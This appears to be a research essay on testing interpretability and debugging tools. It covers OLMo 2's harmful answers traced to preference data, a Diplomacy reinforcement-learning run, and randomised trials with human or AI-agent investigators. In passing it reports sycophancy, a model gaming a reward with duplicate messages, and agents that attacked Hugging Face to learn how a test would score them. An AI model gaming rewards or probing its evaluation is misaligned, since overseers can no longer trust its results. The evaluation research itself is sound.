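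Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data. A coarser fix, dropping every pair that involved the four most suspect models, reduced harmful answers even more, by 84%, with no clear loss in mathematics. But this may have removed far more data. If all twenty models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs, or 139,000, would have involved at least one of the four. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, so dropping four at random would be a useful control.

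### Predictions, repairs and new releases

The OLMo 2 behaviour would also suit the prediction task, because the failure rate varies widely between prompts. The model complied about 7% of the time with one harmful request that had a word limit. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, it complied 95% of the time. It always refused the same request without the word limit. A diagnosis that mentions only formatting instructions doesn't explain the difference between 7% and 95%.

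If p is the predicted failure rate for a prompt and f is the rate measured over 100 answers, the score is:

error = average of (p − f)²

Predicting the average failure rate of 34% for each of these three prompts gives an error of 0.187. Predicting 50% with a word limit and 0% without one gives an error of 0.129, and predicting 20%, 80% and 0% gives 0.013. Whoever writes the new prompts should not know the proposed diagnosis, and should include harmless requests and other near misses.

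For repairs, the organisers need to set a limit in advance on how much damage is acceptable. With OLMo 2, a developer who tolerates no loss in mathematics would remove pairs, but one who tolerates a small loss might instead swap the answers within those pairs, which prevented a larger number of harmful answers. Without a limit, the advocates of each method could claim to have won. The limit should also cover delays for users, since resampling and some kinds of steering slow a product down.

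Testing whether a tool can find changes between releases requires investigators who don't already know what changed. Xiao and Aranguri credit their clustering method with revealing the harmful OLMo 2 answers. But in their longer account on Goodfire's website, they say they first noticed the behaviour in a collection of real users' prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it again. Other researchers could test whether the method finds unknown changes by applying it to two checkpoints they have never examined, while a second group asks a language model to compare the checkpoints' answers.

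The same task could test a claim about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that, before release, good debugging tools might have helped OpenAI trace its testers' feeling that the model was "off" to a specific change. OpenAI could give investigators both versions of the model and the testers' original comments, then count how many identified the sycophancy with and without such tools. The investigators would need to be unaware of the episode, so a more recent and less famous update would work better.

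### A Diplomacy run that stopped improving

Yan and colleagues examined two training runs in which Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, learned to play Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. One run kept improving, while the other levelled off. The runs lasted 25 steps each, produced 6,400 game records and cost about $30,000. The failure was unplanned, but these were research runs and no customer used the resulting models.

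The researchers sampled 900 records from each run, 1,800 in all, and ran them through a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They then applied an SAE with 262,000 features to Gemma's activations. Because the method needs only transcripts, an engineer could also use it with a closed model. But its features describe the text of the games, not the computation inside the model that played them.

The two runs had similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 onward a classifier using 20 SAE features could tell which run a game came from, with an AUC of at least 0.8. Most of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the model correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the model in the successful run learned to use this command.

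This is a plausible clue to what went wrong, but the researchers didn't compare it with a simple count of how often each model used the command, which might have shown the same difference at step 6 with almost no effort. They did use text searches to check another finding, that the model had started sending duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which did not.

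Distinguishing two runs is also easier than predicting that one will fail. Any two runs may come to differ in harmless ways, such as how they greet other players, and a classifier could use those differences to tell them apart. To test the early warning, researchers would have to fix the feature and a threshold in advance, then apply them to new runs before anyone knew the outcome. To test the explanation, they could repeat the failed run several times with the command made easier to learn, and compare the results with unchanged repeats.

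Yan and colleagues tested whether their hypotheses could improve play by adding ten of them to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the added text and ten without, but their t-value of 2.91 fits 20 games in each group. With ten games in each group, the t-value would be about 2.06, and the difference would narrowly miss the 5% significance level. A fair baseline would be ten tips of similar length from a strategy guide.

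### A randomised trial with 97 investigations per group

Comparing methods on a task does not show how much a tool helps an engineer who already has others. A randomised trial could. A developer that wanted to know whether an SAE helps people trace failures to training data might run it as follows:

1. The developer collects failures that users or testers have reported but nobody has explained.
2. For each failure, it randomly gives half of the investigators the SAE. Everyone has the model, its checkpoints, searchable training data, ordinary probes and two working days.
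3. Each investigator submits one cause, in the form of a list of at most 30,000 training examples.
4. Staff who don't know which group an investigator was in remove those examples and retrain the model. For comparison, they also retrain it after removing the same number of examples at random.
5. A diagnosis is correct if the failure rate is at most half the rate after random removal.

The 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri removed would probably pass this test, because removing them reduced harmful answers by 63%. The faulty translations that Anthropic linked to Opus 4.6's language switching would pass only if removing them reduced the switching.

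The number of investigations depends on how large an effect the developer wants to detect. If 40% of diagnoses are correct without the SAE and 60% with it, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power. The 0.5 is the average of the two success rates. The two terms in the brackets come to 1.386 and 0.582, so n = 1.968² / 0.04 = 96.8, or 97 investigations per group. Smaller effects require many more:

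| Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Investigations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 388 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 40% | 80% | 23 |

If 39 of the 97 investigators without the SAE found the right cause, at least 53 of the 97 with it would need to find it for the difference to be statistically significant. A trial with ten people in each group could detect only a very large effect.

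The calculation treats the investigations as independent, but two people working on the same easy failure are both likely to succeed. Randomly choosing which investigators of each failure get the SAE prevents one group from getting the easier problems. The developer also needs varied failures, because the SAE may have a suitable feature for some and not for others. Twenty failures with about five investigators per group would give better evidence about future failures than two failures with about fifty per group.

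A third group could receive the same SAE with its labels shuffled. If these investigators did as well as those with the real labels, the benefit probably came from something else, such as the interface prompting people to read more examples.

Retraining would be expensive. Xiao and Aranguri examined only one OLMo 2 behaviour in depth because each test required a complete round of preference training. The organisers could run fewer rounds by grouping reports that list mostly the same examples. They would still have to test the wrong diagnoses, since nobody knows in advance which are wrong.

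### Using AI agents as investigators

The trial would need 194 investigations, or 388 working days at two days each. AI agents could do the investigations much faster, and many companies would want to know whether a tool helps agents anyway. But a result for agents may not apply to people.

In the Diplomacy study, 32 volunteers read pairs of short extracts and guessed which came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Eight of the 18 hypotheses made their guesses more accurate, and the other ten made them less accurate. A hypothesis about the model switching into foreign languages raised language models' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered the volunteers' by 28. Yan and colleagues note that several of the extracts the volunteers saw contained no foreign language. With only 277 answers in total, the figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain.

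Agents may also ignore a tool, as they often did in AuditBench. The organisers should therefore compare everyone assigned to the tool, including agents that never opened it, with everyone who was not. Leaving those agents out could make the groups differ, because agents that choose to use a tool may be more thorough. Counting how often agents used the tool would help explain a disappointing result.

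Repeated runs of one agent are easy to do, but they tend to miss the same things. Running it 97 times with and without the SAE on one failure would show little about other failures or other agents. The organisers would need to use several agents and choose failures that postdate the agents' training data, because an agent that had read about the OLMo 2 study could name the cause without investigating. They should also keep the retraining results on a separate system, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn how a test would score them.

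A company could use agents for the full trial and have people repeat a random sample of the investigations. It would have to rerun the agents' investigations when it adopted a stronger model for them, because a stronger agent might make better use of the SAE or find the cause without it.
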